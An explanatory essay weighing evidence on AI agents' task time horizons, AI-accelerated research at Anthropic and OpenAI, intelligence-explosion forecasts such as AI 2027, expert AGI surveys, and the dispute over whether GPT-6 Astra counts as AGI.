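OpenAI and Google have released figures on how often agents succeed at tasks that their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from these figures that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also estimates the METR horizons of the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Those horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates from staff tasks.

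Part of the gap comes from the way METR counts time. METR timed people who had general skills but were new to the work, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting the OpenAI comparison for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of about a factor of three, which would close in six or seven months on the usual trend. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

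OpenAI's figures can support either side, depending on the success rate used to measure the time horizon. OpenAI reported in November that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If one fits a METR-style curve to each month's two figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubles every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. But the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16.

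This calculation is rough, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests how Naam and the optimists could both be right. Agents now succeed at many more of the hard tasks, but the tasks a researcher can hand over without checking have hardly become longer. The second fact probably matters more for the direct inference and for reading (a).

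### Coding agents and the speed of AI research

The indirect inference became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, agents take over an AI company's programming, which speeds up its research. The faster research produces better agents sooner, and they speed up the research again. According to Naam, the forecast's fast version had agents completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take people more than a year by the end of 2027.

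The inference doesn't require agents to be good at everything. It does require that the work they speed up makes up most of what research consists of. If agents make a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall pace rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If programming is half of the work of research and agents make it ten times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast programming would only double the pace. To make research ten times as fast, a company would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, including choosing what to study and judging whether a result is right.

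In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the early part of such a curve gives little information about where it will end. Agents presumably took over the easiest work first, and the last tenth of the work could take longer to automate than the rest.

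METR then investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Their report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main public evidence. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

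According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Under the formula above, this is consistent with a doubling overall if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. However, the 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which are poor evidence.

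Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. METR also depends on the company's permission for such access. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of the period, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw internal figures that Naam and the economists lacked, so its judgement deserves some extra weight, though outsiders can't tell how much.

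METR's earlier test on a real research problem gave less impressive results, and its details are public. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% gain takes people about $2,500 of labour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to find improvements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement, and its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents were therefore more cost-effective than people for small improvements, but not for large ones. The models tested predate Claude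 Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

OpenAI's November figures help explain why speeding up all of research is hard. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach "High" capability for AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets that threshold and decides when a model has crossed it.

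### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

A doubled pace would bring forward any date in a forecast, but it wouldn't by itself make progress keep accelerating. Suppose each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three, and the infinite series takes twelve months in total. If each year's worth of progress is also twice as hard as the last, the two effects cancel, and research continues at twice the old pace. The forecast depends on whether the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

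METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that analysis, which Anthropic redacted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening in 2027 "after all", which suggests he had come to expect it later than his original scenario did. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about AI risks think the extreme ones are a few years away. The twelve-month series shows how a serious forecaster can reach such an early date, but its main assumption, that the doublings continue, rests on only about one year of data.

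### Why surveys give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. In late July, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

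A forecaster could accept several of these dates at once. The Institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that agents couldn't do could delay AGI by that definition for years after they had taken over most office work. The later Metaculus date is for a system that must also handle some robotics but is tested on far fewer skills. Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for an explosion in AI research, which might come before a system met either definition.

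Different definitions probably don't explain the whole two-decade gap. The Institute's experts also seem to expect slower progress, and the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress considerably. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. The next survey will show how much that evidence changes the experts' views.

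### Forecasts that missed

Agents have improved faster than METR's original trend, in which the 50% time horizon doubled every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so two doublings would have brought the horizon to four hours by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

Cotra allowed for faster growth, but her forecast was still too low. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though she didn't take that figure literally. If The Information's account of the new chart is right, GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile in September.

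According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued that better training environments would bring gradual progress, expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a 2x speedup for Anthropic. His forecast may have been less wrong than that suggests, because the low end of METR's range is 1.3.

AI research seems to have sped up sooner than *AI 2027* predicted, even though agents can do only much shorter tasks than it expected. Thezvi puts Anthropic's doubled pace of research several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Naam calculates that the original forecast overestimated the length of real research tasks agents can do by more than 100 times. If both are right, Anthropic doubled its pace with agents that can reliably do only a few minutes of real work at a time. The company told METR that AI had helped mainly by assisting people, and less by working alone.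 A forecaster who waits for agents to do month-long projects before expecting faster research could therefore be too late, and faster research doesn't show that agents can do such projects.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, some people moved from forecasting AGI to saying it had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said it had arrived. Both run companies that benefit when people believe this. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or standard of evidence.

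The most striking result in Astra's favour was its near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its reasoning preserved, but ARC Prize said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The AGI Society, which promotes AGI research, also considered other results and found them uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was announced within days of the two statements, but it came from a more capable internal model. Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof, so the discovery is evidence about OpenAI's research and not about Astra.

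Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, rejected Huang's statement. He pointed to a test of ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. Completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system was general. Setting a standard in advance prevents either side from changing the requirements after seeing the results, although Marcus and Brundage still chose the tasks and the threshold themselves. The AGI Society listed many other proposed tests, starting with Turing's imitation game, some of which nobody had tried on Astra. It concluded that researchers accept none of them as the test for AGI.

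OpenAI's own 2018 definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, gives a clearer answer than the argument over tests. A month after Astra's release, agents at OpenAI independently completed an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These were computer tasks in a field the company knows well and wants to automate, so the same agents seem unlikely to outperform people at most other work. Brockman has a better case under Chollet's definition, which is based on learning new skills from little experience. That case depends on how many similar games Astra had practised on, which OpenAI has not disclosed.
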